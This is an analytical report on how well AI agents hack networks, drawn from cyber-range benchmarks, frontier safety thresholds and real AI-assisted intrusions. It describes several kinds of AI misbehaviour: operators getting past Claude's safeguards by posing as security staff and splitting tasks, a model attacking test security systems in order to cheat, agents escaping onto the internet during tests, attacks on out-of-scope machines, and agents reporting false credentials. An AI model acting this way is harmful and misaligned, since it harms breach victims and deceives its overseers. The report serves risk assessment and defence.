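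An intruder who learns from failures can do better than one who just repeats the attempt. Jiang and colleagues attributed 77 failed attack chains to the agent's execution rather than to the chains themselves. Of these, 14 succeeded when the agent was given 100 more turns, compared with 31 when it was given a diagnosis of what had gone wrong.

### Tests on short chains

A cyber range is a closed network of test machines on which researchers can run attacks safely. Jiang and colleagues built 1,148 of them automatically. The ranges contain 287 attack chains, each set in four networks of different sizes. Every chain runs through three vulnerable machines. The researchers gave four AI models one attempt at each range, with a limit of one hour and 300 turns. In the main test, they told the agents which known flaw each target had and gave them any credentials they needed, but did not tell them how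 to exploit the flaws.

The last column below is calculated from the two before it. It shows the average success rate at each of the later two steps among the runs that got that far.

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Implied success at each later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 87% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 79% |
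| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 73% |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that 24.5% to 47% of the runs that took over the first machine failed later, which they call a gap in sustained compromise. But every model did better at each later step than at the first. The losses come from having to succeed several times in a row, and there is no sign in the figures that agents get worse as they go deeper. The comparison slightly understates how well models did at the first step, because refusals at the outset counted as failures. The one-hour limit may have lowered success at the later steps, since a run that spent a long time on the first machine had less time for the other two.

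Agents did much worse when they had to find the weaknesses themselves. Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of the ranges when given only the entry address and the goal, and 20.1% when also given a map of the network. Information about the flaws and the necessary credentials raised its success rate to 55.7%. Network size mattered less. Kimi-K3's success rate fell from 60.8% with about seven visible machines to 50.2% with about fifty, although it used 70% more tool calls on the larger networks.

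*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on eight hand-built networks, seven of which had attack chains of five or six machines each. Of the 156 machines in the eight networks, 43 were part of an attack chain and 113 were decoys. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. On average it took 31.71% of the targets when it knew only the entry points, and 46.34% when it had concrete hints, such as which known flaws were present or where to find leaked credentials. The other five systems averaged between 5.68% and 15.04% without hints. These are percentages of individual targets, so they don't mean that GPT-5.5 took over nearly a third of the networks completely.

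Each system had three attempts, so we can test the independence assumption. If each attempt had an independent 31.71% chance of success on every target, GPT-5.5 would have succeeded at least once on about 68% of the targets. It succeeded on 43.90%. Retries helped, but the model often failed on the same targets again.

Some failures depended on chance. In one attempt on a messaging server, GPT-5.5 used a ready-made attack tool that didn't work. In another, it wrote its own exploit and took control of the machine.

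### Longer chains and newer models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has used longer attacks. Folkerts and colleagues at AISI designed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network in which an agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, that include stealing credentials and moving between machines. The network has about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

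Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in April 2026. The Decoder reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

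A small improvement in skill can produce a jump like this on a long chain. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a success rate of about 96.3% at each step, after any retries. Finishing 6 times in 10 would require 98.4%. Improving by about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of completed attacks. The real steps differ in difficulty, but the same effect means that a model with a low score on a long chain may need only a small improvement to finish it.

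GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but it took fewer than a third of the targets in the ranges that Liu and colleagues built. The two tests used different networks and different token budgets. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt at The Last Ones. In the test by Liu and colleagues, which had a two-hour limit, GPT-5.5 used about 37 million on average. Scores from tests with tight limits may therefore understate what a patient attacker could get from the same model.

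The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, almost completed the full simulation in The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached about the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which put open models roughly seven months behind. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore afford dozens of DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, though a weaker model may keep failing at the same step.

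AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It simulates a company with separate corporate, management and research networks. An agent starts with a network connection but no credentials, and has to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

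Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several reasons for caution. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network was small and used no cloud services, and nobody was responding to alarms. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first taking over the outer machines, so the attack needed fewer steps than AISI had intended.

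Zero Energy is strong evidence that agents can now find a path through a network and follow it to the end. It is weaker evidence about old passwords and unpatched flaws, because the models did their own security research and devised new techniques when they got stuck. The Last Ones is more relevant to the argument about existing weaknesses, because AISI built a weak path into it for models to find.

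### Where agents break off

Liu and colleagues examined failed attacks and found that agents spent many steps on machines with no usable weakness. Nearly three quarters of the machines in these ranges were decoys, so poor choices wasted a lot of effort. An experienced human tester would first decide which machines were worth attacking, for example by considering what each one was likely to lead to.

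Agents also failed to use machines they had already taken over. In one range, an agent had to take over a company wiki, find credentials there for the company's code store, and look through the code for a flaw in another program. Agents took over the wiki but didn't search it thoroughly for credentials, so they never found the rest of the path. None of the six systems solved the task without hints. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, failed in the same way.

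GPT-5.5 did better in another range. It found an administrator's login details in a database on the first machine it captured and used them to log in to a website on the next network. There it used a key to gain full control of the machine and moved on to a third network. The attack ended because GPT-5.5 didn't obtain the credentials for the last target.

Credentials are well suited to linking the steps of an attack because they often work on machines other than the one where the intruder finds them, while a flaw usually gives access only to the machine that has it. But the results of these tests don't show how often a reused credential connected one step to the next. Liu and colleagues list credential reuse as a technique in only one of their eight ranges and credential discovery in two. The range in which GPT-5.5 used the administrator's login has neither label, so the labels miss some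 cases.

Verizon's figures on real breaches give a better idea of how often this happens. Credential abuse began 13% of breaches and occurred at some stage in 39%. If both figures cover the same breaches, about 26% involved credential abuse only after the intruder was inside, twice as many as began with it. People carried out most of these attacks. For AI agents, the only evidence is a rough indication from the summer of 2026, when models from several companies reached real systems during tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in most of these cases the models got in by basic means, including reused exposed credentials.

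### Whether graph-based planning helps

An agent working on a long attack has to remember which machines it has reached, which credentials it has found and where it has already tried them. Most agents keep this information in a running transcript, but models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long text, so some researchers store the information separately.

Incalmo, a system by Singer, Lucas and colleagues, puts a layer of ordinary software between the model and the network. As dos Santos describes it, the model specifies a goal, and the software keeps track of machines and credentials. Dos Santos goes further by storing the whole attack in a database as a graph, with each step's preconditions and results. The agent can then query the database for the shortest path to its goal. In a demonstration on a simulated network, the query returned an eight-step path, and the model read about 98%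 less text than it would have by rereading all the records. This was a single run on a network built for the purpose, so it doesn't show that agents with a graph complete more attacks.

Dos Santos argues that no model can reliably recover such a path from a transcript alone. The results on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step test, count against this. Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts. It did so without an attack graph if the later tests kept AISI's original set-up, a standard agent loop that condensed the transcript when it became too long. A graph may still save money or help weaker models.

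A graph also can't contain a password that nobody has looked for. In the wiki case, the agents' main problem was that they hadn't searched the machine they controlled, and better records of what they already knew wouldn't have revealed the missing credentials. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues found that a map of the network raised the four models' success by only 2 to 5 percentage points, far less than information about the network's weaknesses did.

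Records of failure may be more useful. Jiang and colleagues' system repeated 21 of 24 known conflicts when it assembled new chains without a record of which flaws had proved incompatible, and eight when it had the record. The system was building test ranges, not attacking a company, but an attacking agent that kept a record of its failed attempts could likewise spend more of its retries on steps that might work.

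## What tests of AI hacking ability measure and leave out

AI companies test how well their models can hack, partly to decide which safeguards the models need. How dangerous a model is depends on this skill, but also on what the model finds in the world and what it tends to do there. Most tests hold those last two things fixed or leave them out, so their scores don't fully measure the danger.

### Skill, opportunity and inclination

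People use the phrase "dangerous capability" for three things. Skill is what a model can do in a given setting, such as writing an exploit for a flaw that the testers describe to it. Opportunity, which some writing on AI safety calls an affordance, is what the setting offers, such as a working password in a public file. Inclination is what the model tends to do, for example whether it breaks rules to finish a task or refuses to help a criminal.

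Laboratory tests of an AI model's hacking ability don't measure how many leaked credentials still work. About 64% of the working secrets that GitGuardian found in public code in 2022 still worked more than three years later, so an agent that searched the internet for exposed keys would find a great many working ones. If owners cancelled every leaked credential within an hour, the same agent would find few, but the model's test score would be the same because the test machines would be the same.

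The number of leaked credentials that work at any moment is roughly the number that leak each day multiplied by the average number of days they keep working. If 1,000 leak every day and owners cancel each one after an hour, about 42 work at any moment. If they last a year on average, 365,000 do.

A model that could find new flaws might still get in without a password in the first world, where credentials are cancelled quickly. A less skilled model would lose many of its ways in, so the difference between the two worlds is probably largest for models that are cheap, widely available and not especially good at hacking.

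OpenAI has separately tested whether models are inclined to misuse their hacking skill. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulation in which models faced very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra is the better hacker, so a model can gain skill while becoming less inclined to misuse it. Sol ran without its normal safeguards, so the 56% doesn't describe ordinary use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can notice they are being tested.

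### Tests on one target at a time

Many hacking tests give an agent one vulnerable program and check whether the agent can attack it. CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, was hard for agents in 2025, but OpenAI has since stopped using it because recent models score too close to the maximum for it to be useful.

*CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. In its main test, the agent receives a description of a flaw and the unpatched code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

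*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn an input that already triggers a flaw into an exploit that runs code of the attacker's choice without permission. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 the V8 engine used in the Chrome browser, and 193 the Linux kernel. With two hours for each task and standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and Opus 4.6 solved 15.

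Mythos Preview did only about 1.2 times as well as Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, but more than ten times as well on ExploitGym. Part of the reason is that both models do well on CyberGym, which leaves little room for the better one to score much higher. Epoch AI noted the same problem in early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. The two tests also cover different stages of an attack. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that they were most concerned by Mythos Preview's ability to turn the flaws it found into a complete attack, an ability that CyberGym's main test doesn't measure.

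Time limits also affect the scores. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Different models also solved different tasks. Together, the agents solved 239 tasks across all the runs, about 50% more than Mythos Preview solved in two hours.

Newer models have improved on these results. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on an updated version of ExploitGym with 869 tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's results aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because it limited tokens instead of time and kept agents offline.

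### Grading, memorised answers and safeguards

Each ExploitGym target contains a flag, a piece of hidden text that an agent can read only by running code it shouldn't be able to run. An agent that submits the right flag has broken the target's security, but Wang and colleagues counted this as a success only if the agent had used the assigned flaw. They then repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on, such as one that makes it hard to predict where a program keeps its data in memory.

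| Model | Captured the flag | Used the assigned flaw | Still succeeded with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

Mythos Preview's success rate ranges from 5% to 25%, depending on the column. The official score, in the middle column, is useful for comparing how well models exploit a particular flaw. But a real attacker can use any flaw that works, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags by some other route. The first column is therefore a better guide to what agents could do to software with those defences off, and the last column to what they could do with them on. These defences all make flaws harder to exploit, but none would stop an intruder who logged in with a valid password.

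Checking flags automatically matters because agents can be wrong about whether they have succeeded. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-source hacking systems and found that eight reported a false flag on at least one task. Some had mistaken ordinary text for the flag. Replacing the underlying model with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 did not eliminate the problem. A real attacker's agent could make the same mistake and stop before breaking in.

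Models may also recall flaws from their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 patched V8 flaws, but OpenAI thought memory might have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and exploited two new flaws.

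Memorised exploits can make a test overstate how well a model reasons about unfamiliar code. They matter less when the test is meant to measure the danger to neglected systems, because attackers can use memorised exploits too, and an exploit for a flaw from 2023 still works on a machine that nobody has updated since. A score inflated by memorisation may therefore be a fair guide to the risk from old flaws, even though it exaggerates the risk from new ones.

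Testers usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure the most it can do. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters blocked it before it used any tools. An ordinary customer could therefore get less from GPT-5.5 than the scores in the table suggest. The scores are more relevant to someone who has stolen the model or found a way around the filters.

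Attackers look for ways around safeguards. When OpenAI tested its models with requests designed to get forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of them and Sol refused 59%. If Astra's refusals were independent, someone who tried ten such requests would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one through. The real chance may be lower, since OpenAI also has separate filters and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts.

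### Tests on networks, with and without defenders

In a test with a flag, the agent is told what to look for and how to know when it has succeeded, which a real attacker would have to work out. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a more open-ended experiment, in which 40 people had eight hours to find weaknesses in identical copies of a network. Half could use an AI coding agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. This group found more weaknesses and got further into the network, although the best individual score came from someone without AI. The AI group also attacked machines outside the permitted area much more often.

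When Yu and colleagues ran the same AI agent without human help, it didn't get into any of the internal machines. This suggests that people had been supplying something the agent lacked, perhaps a sense of which openings were worth pursuing. But it was a single run with one model, so it doesn't show how stronger models would do.

Another AI system, ARTEMIS, did much better on a university network with 8,000 machines. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that it outperformed nine of the ten human participants. A working network contains whatever old passwords and unpatched machines its owners have left there, so a test like this measures both the attacker's skill and the network's weaknesses. Results from one university can't be assumed to hold for banks, hospitals and small firms.

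Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran something close to the two-worlds thought experiment on a small scale by attacking the same networks with the same AI agent, first without defenders and then with AI defenders that could strengthen the machines and respond to the attack. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker's success fell from 100% to 0% with the best defensive arrangement. On a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. On a company network, it took 45% fewer machines and progressed about a third as fast with defenders present.

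The attacker's skill stayed the same throughout, so these differences came from the defenders. A smaller model defending the company network detected the attacker ten times as fast as the larger one, but it didn't replace the network's credentials and it locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

These defenders had advantages that real security teams often lack. In one setup, the defending agent had full control of every machine. A test network also has no customers to be affected when a hasty change breaks something.

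An agent can also miss an opportunity because it lacks skill. Mamun and colleagues saw agents fail often in a laboratory network that contained leftover administrator credentials. The network also had endpoint protection, software that watches each computer for signs of an attack. A plan written by an expert helped the agents, but they still failed often. Some failures occurred because the test network was unstable, so not all of them are evidence of weak agents or strong protection.

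Stronger models may also struggle to stay hidden. In tests by the security company Irregular, described in OpenAI's system card, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on tasks that involved evading detection. Its scores on undefended networks may therefore overstate what it could do on monitored ones.

### The Cathedral intrusion

In October 2026, the start-up Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, used AI agents to attack Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for weaknesses and report them. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that the agents got in through third-party software. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Washington Post, includes both sides' accounts.

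Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours to find a way in. They reached meeting notes, salary details and internal conversations about advanced AI models. Cathedral argued that weaknesses in ordinary business software can endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that other American companies should take the result as a warning.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. They had seen some business contacts and basic account records, but not its models' code or weights, or customers' exchanges with the models. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral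 replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum.

Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation and thought the researchers had found a serious problem. He considered connections to outside software a risk for companies everywhere, but thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic also said that Cathedral had spent several days attacking Anthropic's software before turning to other companies' products. If so, the 12 hours don't include the failed attempts. A test limited to Anthropic's own software would then have recorded a failure, even though the company could be attacked through its suppliers. Both parties had a stake in how the attack was described, since Cathedral wanted to draw attention to security at AI companies and sells a security product, while Anthropic had a reputation to protect.

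### Whether tests exaggerate the danger

CVE-Bench, CyberGym and ExploitGym test agents on software flaws, but real attackers often abuse credentials as well. Test networks with several machines often contain credentials for agents to find, but the designers decide how many there are and where to put them, so an agent's success rate partly reflects those decisions.

Several features of the tests make agents look more dangerous than they would be in practice. The designers choose targets with known flaws, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system that has no usable weakness. ExploitGym agents also receive the source code and an input that triggers the flaw. In most tests, nobody tries to stop the agent, and setting off an alarm has no consequences.

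Other features of these tests make agents look less dangerous. An agent in a single-target test has to attack the assigned program, even if it would be easier to log in with a leaked password or go through a supplier. It usually has a time limit and few attempts, and it can't abandon a difficult target for an easier one, as a criminal would. An attacker who can choose among thousands of organisations only needs to break into the worst defended, and average scores across a fixed set of tasks don't measure the ability to do that.

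Whether a test overstates or understates the danger probably depends on the victim. A high score against undefended systems probably overstates the danger to a bank that patches quickly and watches its network, but even a low score may understate the danger to a small company with old passwords and nobody reading the alerts.

Researchers could measure opportunity directly by testing one agent on many versions of the same network. They could vary the number of leftover credentials, the age of the patches and how long owners take to cancel a leaked key, then report how the agent's success changes. The experiments with AI defenders already use this method, but they vary the defence instead of the weaknesses.

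A carefully isolated test can still give agents more opportunity than its designers intend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face first got onto the internet during runs of ExploitGym at OpenAI.

### How safety frameworks set thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, includes a Critical threshold for hacking ability. A model meets it if it can find and exploit new flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal. In September 2026, OpenAI named Astra as the first model to meet the threshold. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards.

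The decision depends on what counts as hardened. In OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser, but experts then found that the version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary account.

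Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks, compared with 34 for Sol. Its success rate was 63% on easy tasks, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. It found serious new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it solved none of the seven tasks in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

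The Critical threshold depends partly on the state of the world's defences. If the makers of browsers and operating systems made them secure enough, a model that meets the threshold today might no longer meet it. But the threshold covers only hardened systems, and only new flaws or new strategies. A model wouldn't meet it by being able to break into 100,000 neglected small firms with leaked passwords and old exploits, and cancelling every leaked credential in the world wouldn't change a model's rating.

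OpenAI also has a lower level, High, which it previously assessed partly with CVE-Bench. The assessment therefore included skill at exploiting known flaws, but a CVE-Bench score doesn't depend on how many real systems still have those flaws.

Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low" instead of "very low", because incidents during hacking tests made it less certain how its models are inclined to behave. It did not base the revision on a change in how many weak systems the models could reach.

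There is a reasonable case for leaving opportunity out of these thresholds. An AI company can test its own model before release, but it can't count the world's unpatched machines and has little power over how quickly their owners patch them. A threshold that moved with outside conditions would also be harder to apply consistently. But the same model could do much more harm if it were released in a year when patching had slowed, as it did in 2025.

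A company can partly account for this by adjusting the timing of a release, without changing the threshold. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders next. Early access gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can use similar abilities, if the owners of the affected systems install the patches.

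## Attacks in which people directed AI agents

Attacks on real networks are better evidence of which weaknesses AI agents use than laboratory tests are. In the campaigns that companies have described since November 2025, people set the goal and AI did much of the work.

### How much the agents did alone

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a group sponsored by the Chinese state used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

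Human operators picked the targets and got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote exploits, collected credentials and worked out which systems each credential opened. It also sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. The operators intervened at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for instance to approve an exploit or decide what to copy. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and an operator for two to ten minutes.

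Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. That supports the premise that agents reduce the skilled human work each attack needs. An operator who spends minutes on each target can attack many more of them. But the operators had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as an important discovery.

Anthropic didn't say whether the flaws Claude exploited were already public, so the campaign is poor evidence about the role of old weaknesses, apart from the credentials Claude collected once inside. It is more useful as evidence of how much of the work in an attack an AI agent can do.

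*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reviews more recent campaigns for Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) summarises its findings from more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. In each one, a person broke into a vulnerable web application, left behind a small program for running commands remotely, and handed over to an agent. The agent explored the network, gathered credentials and moved to other machines, while the person made the larger decisions, such as targeting the payment system.

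The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds with a person in control and 1.4 seconds with an agent. Whole attacks may not have sped up as much. In one attack, an agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes, an average of one every 10.5 seconds, so it must have paused between bursts.

These agents were persistent. One tried five methods of gaining more privileges, one after another. The agents mostly relied on familiar open-source tools and known flaws. Every campaign in the review began with a successful break-in, so the review can't show how often such attackers fail to get in.

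### Weak passwords and exposed services

FortiGate devices are firewalls that many organisations also use to give staff remote access. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) how a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 of them, in over 55 countries, between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker looked for devices whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords. The devices did not require a second proof of identity. AWS did not observe the attacker exploiting any flaw in the devices.

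AI probably mattered less for the break-ins than one might assume from the total of 600. Guessing passwords takes only a script, and AWS didn't describe an agent making its own decisions at that stage. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write scripts and plan attacks, and once gave an AI service the layout of a victim's internal network and asked how to get further into it. AWS judged that an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team.

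After getting in, the attacker copied complete databases of account credentials from several organisations. Attempts to exploit known flaws mostly failed because the owners had installed patches or closed off the services, and the attacker then moved on to easier targets. AWS did not say how many devices the attacker tried or how many organisations owned the 600.

A more autonomous attack became public in July. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Clark's employer, the security company Sysdig, considers the first ransomware attack run from start to finish by a language model. Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's data and demand money to restore it. The agent entered a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, through a flaw known since 2025. It then attacked a separate company database exposed to the internet, logging in with an account that had full rights. Sysdig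 doesn't know where the password came from.

The agent encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. It never saved the encryption key, so the victim couldn't have recovered the records even by paying.

Clark based the claim of autonomy partly on speed. After one failed login, the agent diagnosed the problem and sent a working correction in 31 seconds. Its code also contained the running explanations that language models often add. But Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions, so it couldn't tell how much a person had decided in advance. Scholes (2026) reports in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* that Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, thinks a person was still directing the model and appeared unskilled.

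The details of the attack also differ from Clark's summary of it. In the detailed account, the agent tried the default signing key, found that the owner had replaced it, and gave up on that route, whereas the summary attributes the attack partly to the owner never having changed that key. The agent did the damage through the database account, for which it needed only a working password and a database that anyone could reach. Clark also mentions text planted for the agent to read, which suggests that the Langflow server was a decoy and that the report therefore documents only one real victim.

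In another case, the most useful credential was in the victim's own code. Unit 42 described the intrusion in September 2026, and Abdullahi (2026) covered it in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*, the attacker got in through a public web service, and agents then searched the company's code and found an access token written into it. The token opened the system where the company kept its other secrets, including administrators' credentials, and the attacker went on to take keys to its cloud services.

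The attacker then tried to plant a back door in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but failed because the company had restricted who could change those files. Cornelißen considers this the most useful detail in Unit 42's report, since any team could turn on the same protection in an afternoon.

### An agent that found no way in

Unit 42 also studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who let an agent running on a DeepSeek model choose its own targets. In a May 2026 session, the agent searched for recent flaws, downloaded public exploits for them and looked for machines to attack, apparently with no instructions after the initial task.

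The agent first found 84 servers running Langflow. One had a vulnerable version, but the exploit also required one of two settings, and the server had neither. The agent then switched to n8n, a program that automates office tasks, which was running on more than 25,000 systems in China. It sampled about 100 of these, probed roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. The n8n exploit required a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and none of the three had one. The agent scanned more than 50 other systems and found no open forms.

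The same attacker had more success by hand, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other servers. The attacker tried more than 460 targets in all and is known to have compromised about 3% of them. Unit 42 didn't say how many of these the agent tried alone. It also found signs of another batch of attacks, but the attacker had deleted the target list.

The agent therefore needed an unsafe setting as well as unpatched software. Unit 42 concluded that the agent had narrowly failed, since weaker settings would have let it in. The evidence for this is thin, because the agent found no n8n server with such settings. But it had searched only a tiny part of the available systems. If 1% of them had been open to attack, a search of 90 would have missed every vulnerable one about 40% of the time, while the full list would have contained about 250 vulnerable systems. An agent that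 kept searching might have found them.

### Large thefts with little detail about entry

Some of the largest reported thefts are the hardest to link to existing weaknesses. Paubox (2026), an email security company, summarises a report in The Register about suspected state-linked attackers whose AI agents took over 85 accounts in the first four days of July. The agents stole more than 2,500 personnel records, and the operation then expanded to suppliers and at least seven energy companies. Researchers called the operation near-autonomous. Paubox doesn't explain how the agents got into the accounts, how many they tried, or whether they succeeded against the energy companies.

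In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an attacker who collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials in under six hours* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a group of agents there. The agents handled technical problems and changed their internet addresses without an operator. ITPro adds that the credentials belonged to third parties and that the attacker had written instructions for the agents in advance.

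The published summaries don't give the number of accounts the attacker could open with the credentials. The case still matters for the first premise, because an attack like this adds to the supply of leaked credentials, which other attackers can use later, with or without AI.

Live Science reported another large theft, from nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Gambit Security found that a small group had used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Gambit counted 195 million identities, which is more than Mexico's population, so the count probably includes duplicates or people who have died.

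### PaperCut and the age of a known flaw

In August and September 2026, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The servers ran PaperCut's software for managing printing in schools and offices. The agents used a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks through its own network of sensors, tracked the campaign.

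The two flaws were very recent. SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026) notes that attackers were already exploiting them when PaperCut released its patches. Otherwise, the dates and times below (in UTC) come from GreyNoise.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 27 August | Attackers exploit the flaws before a patch exists |
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes an advisory and emergency patches |
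| 31 August, 14:44 | This attacker downloads the advisory and the software, before and after the patch |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real target, in Australia |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign begins |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in that GreyNoise recorded |

The flaws were new when somebody first used them, but they had been public for four days when this attacker started. In organisations that hadn't installed the patch, they counted as security debt under the broader definition, though not yet under Veracode's one-year rule.

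It would be harsh to call that neglect, because organisations had only two full working days between PaperCut's release of the patches on a Thursday and the start of the mass campaign the following Tuesday. In Qualys's data, about 68% of instances of a flaw were still unfixed a week after CISA listed it. An organisation that took six days to install the PaperCut patch would have been faster than most, but the campaign would already have begun.

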